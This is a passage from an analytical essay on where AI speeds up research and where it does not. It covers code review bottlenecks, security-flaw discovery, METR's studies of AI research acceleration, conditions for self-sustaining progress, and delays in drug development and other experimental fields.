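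The logs of CircleCI, a service that builds and tests code automatically, show a similar pattern. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that, across 28 million runs, activity was huge on experimental copies of programs and flat or falling on the main versions. O'Reilly's explanation is that product decisions, design reviews, legal compliance and release procedures were always what held up releases. Even Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June that writing code and tests is rarely what slows things down.

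### Trials that timed developers

Both large studies observe people who chose their tools, a problem that randomized trials avoid. The best-known trial found that AI made developers slower. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers of major open-source projects and had them list 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, each an hour or two long. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them 20% faster, according to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025). Earlier trials had found gains of 21% to 56%, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). AI models of the time probably had little to offer METR's developers because they knew their large, mature projects very well.

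That result is now out of date, and an attempt to update it failed. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The returning ten took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took about 4% less, and it was similarly uncertain whether that effect was real. In February 2026 METR said it considered the data unreliable.

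By then many developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. AI helps most on tasks like these, so the trial was left with tasks on which it helps less. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some ran several agents at once and did something else while they waited, so nobody could tell how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruiting harder.

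METR thinks the true gain was larger than its estimates, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up. Observational studies may instead overstate the gain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites an analysis of 16,223 Microsoft engineers who opened about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, but they may also have had more work to do in those weeks. The size of the speed-up on a single task in December 2026 is therefore unknown, though it would be surprising if AI still slowed developers down. Trials like METR's also stop timing when the developer finishes, so they leave out the ten days the pull request then spends in the queue.

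### Security flaws, where discovery did speed up

Finding security flaws has almost certainly sped up. METR found a sharp rise in published flaws at cURL, and the same happened with the Firefox web browser, Microsoft's products and OpenSSL, which encrypts data sent between computers.

| Software | Flaws published in 2025 | Flaws published in 2026 | Of these, credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 15 |
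| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 18, and possibly 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 26 |

By early August, the US government's general database of software flaws already held as many entries for 2026 as for all of 2025.

A good part of this is because security flaws are easy to check. Someone who claims to have found one can supply an input that crashes the program or an attack that gets in, and the maintainer can run it to see if it works, without judging whether the design is elegant or whether customers want it. Many agents can also search different files at once. When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model, it said that engineers with no security training had asked the model to find ways of taking control of a program overnight, and had a complete working attack by morning.

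The jump also got past the stage where other software work piled up. Microsoft dates each flaw to the day it discloses and fixes it, so its figures reflect review and release as well as the search. Maintainers evidently move faster when waiting would leave a known flaw in their product. Finding a flaw also leaves little to decide about what to build, while a new feature needs decisions at every stage.

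It is harder to say how much safer this makes anyone. Of cURL's 15 AI-credited flaws, 12 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Databases of flaws that attackers have used grew far more slowly. One of them, run by the security company VulnCheck, rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45%. Attackers often take months to exploit a flaw, so the gap may close. But it may also mean that attackers were never going to use many of the newly found flaws.

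These credits may overstate or understate AI's role. For 14 of cURL's 15 AI-credited reports, the record names only an employer that works on AI security, not the method used. At Microsoft, AI is credited with barely 1% of the flaws, so most of the rise is unexplained unless people used AI without mentioning it. Companies had also begun spending far more on finding flaws. Old programs contain a limited number of mistakes, so the rate of discovery may fall once agents have searched them, as it might for Erdős problems, unless AI-written code adds new mistakes as quickly.

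### Whether AI can take over the reviewing

If review is the bottleneck, AI could help by doing the reviewing too. In their model, Demirer and colleagues assume that AI output becomes useful only after a person has reviewed it, and they give each tool a number for how much output an hour of review can cover. Doubling what the AI produces without raising that number adds nothing. Cleaner code raises it, and so does an AI reviewer that people trust to catch what they would have caught. If the number became infinite, that stage would no longer need people.

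By March 2026, 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data used some form of AI review, but it hadn't relieved reviewers much, and reviewing was taking more human effort than before. Infobae reports that AI wrote 23% of review comments and took part in only 10.8% of pull requests. These figures don't show how many faults an AI reviewer misses. Chen and Stratton's measurements also predate the models of the past nine months, which may need fewer corrections.

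Some obstacles to automating code review would remain even if the AI reviewer were more capable. Colleagues read each other's code partly to learn how the program works, so that someone can repair it if it fails overnight. A model that reviews code written by the same model may miss the same errors. Tests don't catch every error either. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist who supervised an AI agent as it wrote scientific software and noticed that one calculation was physically invalid, although it had passed every numerical test.

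Proofs offer a stronger check than tests because a proof covers every input. For example, a proof could show that a program has no memory errors, in which it reads or overwrites data it shouldn't touch. A maintainer could then rule out this kind of failure without trusting whoever wrote the code or reading all of it.

The proofs are narrow in scope. For one library, written for RISC-V processors, they show that test programs that do one thing at a time can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Memory errors are among the most dangerous faults in software, so these proofs are valuable. But the faulty `largest` function, which returned 0 for a list of negative numbers, would pass such a proof because it never touches memory it shouldn't. To catch that mistake, somebody would have to state in formal language what the function should do. That is simple for `largest` but very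 hard for a banking app, where much of the argument in a review is about what the app should do.

Security properties are the best case because nearly every program needs the same ones. A single description, such as "no memory errors," can serve thousands of programs. Ordinary features need a separate description for each project, and reviewing that description becomes the new task for people.

Using Demirer's estimates, the fitted model roughly predicts that releases would rise by about 32% if AI supplied unlimited pull requests that needed no human review or other attention, and people spent the same hours as today assembling projects and preparing releases. If the people who used to write and review code moved to those two stages and doubled the hours spent on them, releases would reach about 2.6 times their original level. Most of that gain comes from moving people, which companies do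 slowly, and the estimates are based on a tool that is now four years old. Agents that also handled releases would remove this limit, but they would add still more new apps to a store where, in early 2026, six in seven new apps got fewer than ten ratings.

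## AI research, where software progress waits for computational experiments

Programmers can test most changes to an app in seconds. Testing a change to the way an AI model learns takes longer, because researchers have to train a model with the change and compare it with one trained the old way. Improving AI is therefore a kind of software development that depends on computational experiments.

### From an idea to a decision

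Suppose a researcher thinks a language model would learn more from the same text if it saw the easy passages first. She spends two days reading what others have tried and four days writing the code. Training one model with the change and an otherwise identical one without it then takes five days. On the last day she scores both models on benchmarks, judges whether the difference is larger than the usual variation between runs, and decides whether to drop the idea, adjust it or try it on a bigger model.

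The cycle has taken twelve days. If AI did everything except the training instantly, the cycle would take five, and she could test ideas 2.4 times as fast. But if the training took an hour instead of five days, the same AI would cut the cycle from about a week to an hour. How much AI can speed up AI research depends largely on which case is more common.

AI already speeds up most of the steps around the training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that the lines of code each of its engineers merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Line counts exaggerate the speedup, as they do in other software, but Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude now takes part in more than 90% of the company's AI research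 and development. Claude is also getting better at research decisions. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers, the models released in 2025 did better half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

Open-ended projects are a harder test. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter, describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, often because of poor data, and left more than half of one budget unspent. The sample was very small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, the agents seem to have failed at the idea and decision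 steps, not for lack of computing.

The training run is the step that AI shortens least. AI can make the training program more efficient, but the gain may be small. *How much has discovery accelerated?* cites the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which sped up one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23% and so cut the total training time by 1%. The operation must have taken up only about 5% of the original training time.

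Experiments also use most of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to runs that didn't directly produce anything the public used.

This may explain an apparent contradiction in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on December 4, 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote there that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Yet he also called compute “perhaps the most important resource” for AI research. If one training run uses fairly little compute, compute matters mostly because researchers need so many runs to find a better algorithm.

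### What researchers expected from unlimited thinking

In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered an extreme case for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). AI would replace each person at their company with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in thinking would make AI improve 2 to 20 times as fast. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of jobs was already waiting for chips.

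The guesses differ partly because the five researchers disagreed about how much more a company could learn from the same chips. They agreed that AI would help most with small experiments, where writing the code usually takes longer than running it. But a technique that fails on a small model may work on a large one. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which worked for GPT-3 but might have done nothing for GPT-2, its much smaller predecessor.

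They also disagreed about how much people could improve at choosing experiments. One suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case picking more of those would help enormously. Another replied that many people already choose well, and that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose. A third saw a large gain in avoiding experiments that answer the wrong question, a mistake researchers often discover only after the run has finished. Some work, such as writing better instructions for a model or adapting it to a narrow purpose, needs almost no chips.

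The interviews are weak evidence for any particular number because they covered only five people, all from the interviewers' own networks. Forethought thinks these five expected faster progress than most of the field did. They were also imagining AI that did not exist in 2024.

In a larger study a year and a half later, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about what happens after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

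In ten of the interviews, a shortage of chips came up as a reason for companies to keep their best models to themselves. Chips that are answering customers' questions can't be used for research. One participant thought that $100,000 of computing might accomplish as much as $1 million spent on researchers' salaries. Within a company, AI systems that do research also compete with experiments for chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless the company buys more chips, some of that computing must be taken from its experiments.

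### Public contests and a company's private data

If AI were greatly speeding up algorithmic progress, public records of that progress might show it. METR's August survey of these records found no clear change of slope in any of them. Two of the records come from contests in small-scale AI research. In one, the nanoGPT contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible on the same hardware. The time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Contestants credited AI in five of the improvements, which together account for a fairly small share of the total. Progress almost stopped between January and August 2025 and has been regular since September. METR can't rule out that people used AI without saying so.

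Entrants in the CIFAR-10 contest compete to train a program, as fast as possible on one chip, to classify small pictures with 94% accuracy. An AI system built by the company Hiverge holds the acknowledged record, which cut the previous best time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. Someone has since claimed 1.83 seconds, but there is some doubt about whether that entry respects the spirit of the rules. Neither gain stands out from those that people made earlier.

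METR's other series have been flat or slowing too.

| Series | What it measures | Progress up to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial program for planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers (mixed-integer programming) | 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in the releases of 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Better solutions to a public library of such problems | Most improvements came in late 2019 and early 2020 |
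| Stockfish | Strength of a chess engine on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no change of pace |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed text | No new record since October 2023 |

Gurobi publishes only one release a year, so a large speedup in 2026 would not have shown up yet. But an older survey found that some programs of this kind used to double in speed every year, so the recent pace is slow by the field's past standards.

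A shortage of chips can't explain most of this. The CIFAR-10 experiment takes two seconds, so a contestant could run it thousands of times a day. If computational experiments were the only thing holding AI research back, the contests with the shortest experiments should have sped up first. The matrix-multiplication exponent, the only one of the seven series that depends on proofs rather than trials, has jumped since August.

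The best later evidence comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to scores for its unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, tracks Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks in one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models.

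The index may overstate Anthropic's progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Overall, METR judges that capabilities are improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration, mostly by assisting people. Staff who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person doesn't carry over to the whole company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but that it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in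 the conclusion. Outsiders can't check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Mowshowitz also points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. That supports the reply that METR's public series miss progress inside the companies. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that disclosing them could show others how to go faster. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with frontier AI development, so people in the public contests may not have had the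 help that Anthropic's own researchers get.

### Whether more thinking can replace more chips

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which leaves the compute Anthropic uses for experiments as a possible cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, because they need the chips to find out which of their extra ideas work. After accounting for those chips, he estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

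Tadepalli's calculation uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by both people and AI. If both labour and compute double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46, so AI alone would produce a bit less than half of the gain. This distinction matters for predictions even if the company bought the extra chips because of the AI, since a company that runs short of chips would get only the smaller gain.

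Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experimental compute, which puts no ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up progress. The five researchers in Forethought's interviews seem to have assumed that compute limits progress more, since the formula gives a 42-fold speed-up from 900 times as much labour, twice their most optimistic guess. With an elasticity below 1, like the one Jones assumes for research tasks, fixed compute would cap the speed-up, while with one well above 1, extra labour could make up for almost any shortage of compute.

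Nobody has measured well how easily labor can replace computing power in AI research. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that economic models of AI usually set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, but those figures are based on how whole economies substitute machines for workers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research from how companies changed their mix of staff and chips as relative prices changed. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution.

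The same history can support different conclusions about how well researchers can substitute for compute, because it is unclear whether better models need bigger experiments. Suppose a company's chips grow tenfold while its staff doubles. Each researcher then has five times as much compute, and if small experiments are as informative as before, compute has become abundant. But suppose the company's largest model also takes ten times as much compute to train, and a useful experiment has to be nearly as large. The company can then run only about as many useful experiments as before, and each researcher gets about half as many. Whether progress held up in those years therefore has different implications for substitution in each case.

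A direct experiment would give teams random amounts of labour and compute, but this is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume rather than test that algorithmic progress follows from investment in compute. In their model, a slowdown in compute would therefore slow algorithmic progress too, and labour alone could never set off runaway progress. The model fits the record from 2019 to 2025, when compute and the length of the tasks AI could complete both grew at steady rates. But because the two grew together, we can't tell from this record what would happen to one without the other.

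Optimists reply that efficiency gains let researchers do more with a fixed supply of chips. Estimates of these gains vary widely. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given capability in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the decline at about sixfold a year for frontier models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a 16- to 60-fold decline a year for models that match a capability others have already reached, including training after pretraining. Catching up is probably easier than going first, so this last figure is weaker evidence about research at the frontier.

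A sixfold efficiency gain would let a company repeat last year's experiments with a sixth of the chips, but it usually needs to know what works on next year's model. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 times at small ones. If so, efficiency gains help least with the small experiments that were supposed to relieve the chip shortage. They add that the difference may reflect what companies chose to look for, since researchers had little reason to search for methods that work on small models while the supply of chips was growing quickly. A company short of chips might find some.

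### When acceleration would sustain itself

Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make progress faster and faster without any growth in chips or human researchers, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. A speed-up like Anthropic's doesn't prove that it has begun, because each round of improvement may contribute less than the one before. Their condition is

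r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, c measures how strongly greater efficiency raises model capability, and e measures how strongly more capable models raise research effort. If the product of the three is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. If it is below 1, progress gradually slows to a stop.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate c at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those 7 points triple research effort again, which requires an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research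 about 15% more productive.

The best available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI on engineering work. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that figure, but even if it is right, productivity rose by only about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of about 12 times over the same 16 points. Staff were reporting a gain of that size by October 2026, but they were using newer models, and the reports came from the informal polls to which METR gave little weight.

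The threshold is uncertain. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, rather than threefold, r rises to about 1.6 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 9%, almost exactly the current estimate. But research effort has probably also been growing faster than before, which would push the threshold back up.

A shortage of chips would mainly lower e. When researchers can't test their extra ideas, a better model adds less and less research effort, so the product can rise above 1 for a while and then drop below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts for another reason. AI will probably improve some parts of training much more than others, as AlphaEvolve did with its single operation, and the parts it can't improve will eventually account for most of the cost. AI might also speed up only the work that is easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and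 leave the search for new kinds of model to people.

In Tadepalli's model, the same loop needs two conditions to keep going. AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, because otherwise those tasks hold up the rest. The output that AI gets from each chip must also grow fast enough, because otherwise automation only spreads the same chips over more tasks. Each condition holds if a certain ratio is above 1, and Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the spread of automation and 1.07 for efficiency. An efficiency ratio of 1.07 means that doubling the total research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the loop needs a factor of more than 2.

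Because the estimates are so uncertain, Tadepalli also ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their published range. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. He warns against reading this as a probability, and says that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty. The companies are best placed to supply that rate.

Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out the computing that experiments need, so the 49% applies when nobody has to wait for a training run. The model also holds the number of chips fixed, but the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and companies use revenue from better models to buy more chips. That growth depends on construction and electricity, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

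## Which fields depend on physical experiments, and what makes those experiments slow

A company can often finish a training run sooner by buying more chips, but a biologist can't make a mouse age faster that way. Biomedical research has a lot of delays, though many have little to do with biology. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that mouse colonies take many months to breed and shared instruments have waiting lists. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and permission to study people, animals or protected genetic data takes many months more.

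Most of these delays have one of four causes. Some processes are hard to speed up, and some instruments are scarce. Each sample costs money, so researchers collect fewer than they would like. Studies of people require finding volunteers and following the rules that protect them. Money, extra machines and better reasoning greatly shorten some of these delays but barely affect others.

### What can shorten a wait

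A laboratory can do little to speed up some biological processes. If a line of cells divides once a day, growing a million cells from one takes 20 days. A second incubator doesn't shorten that, though it lets the laboratory test something else in the meantime. A team that plans ahead and starts from a stock of a thousand cells needs only ten days. It is harder to avoid waiting for animals to age, and Blekhman notes that some mouse models of disease give their first useful result only once the animals are old.

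Enrolling more patients can shorten some clinical trials. Suppose a cancer trial ends when 100 patients have relapsed, and 2% of the patients still in remission relapse each month. The trial takes about 11 months with 500 patients and about 5 months with 1,000. But finding out whether a drug causes harm after five years takes five years, however many patients enrol.

More money can relieve a shortage of instruments, but slowly, because a new accelerator or large telescope takes years to build. Better reasoning can get more out of the existing ones. The random error in a measurement shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so physicists need four times as many collisions to halve it. An accelerator that has already run for five years would have to run for another fifteen. A better analysis that cut the error by 20% using the same collisions would match the effect of having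 about 1.56 times as much data, or nearly three more years of running. These gains end once the analysis has extracted all the information in the data, and no analysis can supply collisions at an energy the machine doesn't reach.

When the cost of each sample limits an experiment, more money is the obvious remedy. A phase 3 trial, the last and largest kind before approval, costs about $53,000 per patient on average, and an early trial of a drug for blood diseases costs about $349,000 per patient, according to *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). Reasoning can help by finding a more effective drug, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter of the patients. For an average phase 3 trial of 630 people, that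 would save around $25 million, unless the regulator wanted the larger number to look for rare side effects.

Extra machines help least with delays caused by rules and recruitment. In April 2025 the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials, said that enrolling patients faster was the largest opportunity to shorten trials. Money can pay for more clinics, and AI might find eligible patients in medical records or draft the paperwork. But patients still have to agree to take part, and an ethics committee still has to meet. Similar delays occur outside laboratories. Jones gives the example of an economist who wants to use confidential US government records. She has to propose the project to the Census Bureau, wait for its approval, work at a secure data centre and have the results cleared before she can publish them. AI could write her code faster, but that wouldn't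 shorten the wait for approval.

Experiments are often delayed for several reasons at once, and a laboratory can sometimes remove the avoidable delays. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company also built its own animal facility, had its experimental protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman credits the speed to the rebuilt laboratory rather than the AI, which seems a little unfair, since a 24-hour laboratory would stand idle if chemists needed a month to design each compound. Still, the example suggests that much of the delay in early drug research is time spent waiting for facilities, approvals and staff.

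### One cancer drug, from target to approval

Drug development combines all four causes, and its delays are unusually well documented. According to Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, the first stage for a cancer drug covers all the laboratory and animal work and ends when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permits testing in people. Phase 1 looks for a safe dose in a small group. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 uses larger trials to test whether it does. The FDA then reviews the results and decides whether to approve the drug.

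Companies often begin one phase before the previous one has finished, so the table gives the time from the start of each stage to the start of the next. The figures are Sertkaya and colleagues' averages for cancer drugs, except in the laboratory stage, for which they used the same duration and success rate in every disease. The last column follows from the success rates.

| Stage | Months until the next stage | People per trial | Cost per candidate | Candidates that go on | Candidates needed for one approval |
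|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animals | 31 | none | $7.0 million | 68% | 24 |
| Phase 1 | 19 | 58 | $8.1 million | 62% | 17 |
| Phase 2 | 32 | 137 | $14.5 million | 27% | 10 |
| Phase 3 | 39 | 293 | $37.7 million | 43% | 2.7 |
| FDA review | 10 | none | $2.6 million | 86% | 1.2 |

Developing a cancer drug takes 131 months, or about 11 years, and only 4.1% of candidates succeed, compared with an average of 8.5% across all diseases. A successful cancer drug costs about $85 million in cash, including studies after approval. Adding the cost of the failures raises this to about $600 million. Adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, which Sertkaya and colleagues put at 11% a year, brings the total to $1.2 billion, so waiting accounts for about half of the full cost.

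These figures use data from 2000 to 2018, and development has become slower since. Median clinical development time across the industry reached 10 years in 2025, matching the longest of the past decade, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Sertkaya and colleagues' averages imply about seven years from the first human trial to approval, although the two sources may not measure quite the same thing. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months. Trials also became longer overall because a larger share were cancer trials, which are slow to enroll patients even though they enrolled them faster than before.

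Cancer trials also show that size isn't the main reason trials take so long. The average phase 3 cancer trial enrols fewer than half as many people as the average for all diseases, yet phase 3 lasts 58 months for cancer and 38 for all diseases. IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) reports that enrolment takes significantly longer in cancer than in other areas. Follow-up probably also lengthens cancer trials, since many measure how long patients survive.

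### If every thinking step were instant

Nobody has divided those 131 months into thinking and waiting, so any estimate of what AI could save needs assumptions. Suppose that thinking takes up half of the laboratory stage, the whole FDA review, and three months of each of the three trial phases, for design and analysis. Counting the whole review is generous, since the FDA and the company spend part of it waiting for each other's answers. If AI made all this thinking instant, it would save 34 months, so the drug would take 97 months, or about 8 years, and development would be 1.35 times as fast. Even if the entire laboratory stage were thinking, with no cell cultures or animals, the drug would still take nearly 7 years, and development would be 1.6 times as fast.

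AI could reduce the cost of a clinical trial by more than it reduces the time. Sertkaya and Berger found that patient costs, such as recruitment and medical procedures, make up 10% to 70% of a trial's cost, depending on the disease and phase. The rest pays for things like ethics approvals, data checks, monitoring and project management. Much of that is office work, and AI might do a good part of it without shortening the trial.

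Neither speed-up is close to the tenfold acceleration that Amodei expects in biology. But his forecast doesn't require each drug to take a tenth of the time. A long process delays new drugs, but the number that arrive each year depends on how many drugs companies start developing and how many of those fail. If companies started developing ten times as many equally promising drugs, then some years later ten times as many would reach patients annually.

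Companies would still need patients to test the drugs on. By the averages in the table, they need around 4,000 trial volunteers for each cancer drug approved, and roughly four-fifths of those volunteers test drugs that fail. Better reasoning might help most by reducing these failures. If it doubled the share of drugs that pass phase 2, companies would need about a third fewer volunteers for each approval, although each drug would still take just as long to test.

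So far AI seems to have improved drugs' odds of passing phase 1 but not phase 2. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that small companies using AI passed phase 1 with 75% of their drugs over the latest three years, substantially more than similar companies that did not use it, but did about as well as the others in phase 2. The group was small, and success rates for the whole industry hadn't changed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes an earlier comparison in which AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1 nearly 90% of the time but passed phase 2 at the usual rate of about 40%. The review cites Bender and colleagues' explanation that most of these drugs act on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. Phase 1 mostly tests the compound, while phase 2 also tests the idea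 about the disease, so a well-designed molecule will still fail if that idea is wrong.

The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, has fallen about 80-fold in six decades, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, even though computers and laboratory instruments improved enormously. Stricter rules and better existing drugs probably explain part of the decline, so the new tools may have helped, but not enough to prevent it.

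Redesigning a clinical trial can save as much time as making all the thinking instant. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses figures from a trial of treatments for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, in which one organization tests several drugs side by side at 54 shared clinics. It assumes that each drug takes 37 months to get through a combined phase 2 and phase 3, which is 43 months less than the 6.7 years the two phases typically take in sequence. Each drug needs about 160 participants and costs $21.2 million, and setting up the platform cost $2.3 million. Combining the two phases can save time even without a platform. A company still has to persuade regulators and clinics to accept the design, but reasoning contributes far more by improving the trial than by speeding up the paperwork.

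### Eight fields compared

For most fields, nobody has published a timeline like the one for drugs. Official statistics on research spending offer a rough substitute, since a field that relies on experiments should spend more on equipment. The table shows equipment spending as a share of total research and development spending at American universities in the 2024 financial year. The equipment figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Imputed amounts for total and federally financed higher education R&D equipment expenditures*, and the totals come from its *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. The descriptions of what each field waits for are judgements.

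| Field | What researchers mostly wait for | What could shorten the wait | Equipment as a share of research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | People to read and explain finished proofs | More readers, clearer proofs | 1.8% |
| Theoretical physics | Measurements that favour one theory over another | Experiments in other branches of physics | 7.7% (all physics) |
| Particle physics | Collisions at a few accelerators | New accelerators, better analysis | 7.7% (all physics) |
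| Astronomy | Telescope time and rare events in the sky | More telescopes, better choice of targets | 4.4% |
| Materials science | Making and testing each sample | Money, more machines, better predictions | 7.1% |
| Cell biology | Cells and animals to grow | Parallel experiments, and little else | 3.1% (all biology) |
| Drug development | Patients to enrol and respond | Better drugs, new trial designs, simpler rules | 1.3% (health sciences) |
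| Economics | Access to data, and events such as recessions | Faster approvals | 0.5% |

The last column is a poor measure of how much a field depends on experiments. Health sciences, which include research on patients, rank below pure mathematics, and the humanities spend 1.9% on equipment, more than either. Equipment spending reflects only one of the four causes of delay, the scarcity of instruments. The largest cost in clinical research is probably people, and a mouse colony needs food and staff more than machines.

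The data also leave out the spending that would best reveal experimental work, because universities don't pay for the largest accelerators or for most of the drug industry's trials. Physics is a single category, so its figure doesn't separate theorists from teams that build detectors. Statisticians estimated 49% of the equipment spending in mathematics because some universities supplied no figure. Salaries and other types of cost might be more informative, but the survey breaks those down only for all fields together.

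The fields fall into two fairly clear groups. Physics, chemistry and materials science spend 7% to 8% on equipment, while mathematics and economics spend less than 2%. Computer science spends 4.1%, more than biology, which is consistent with a field whose experiments need machines but no laboratory.

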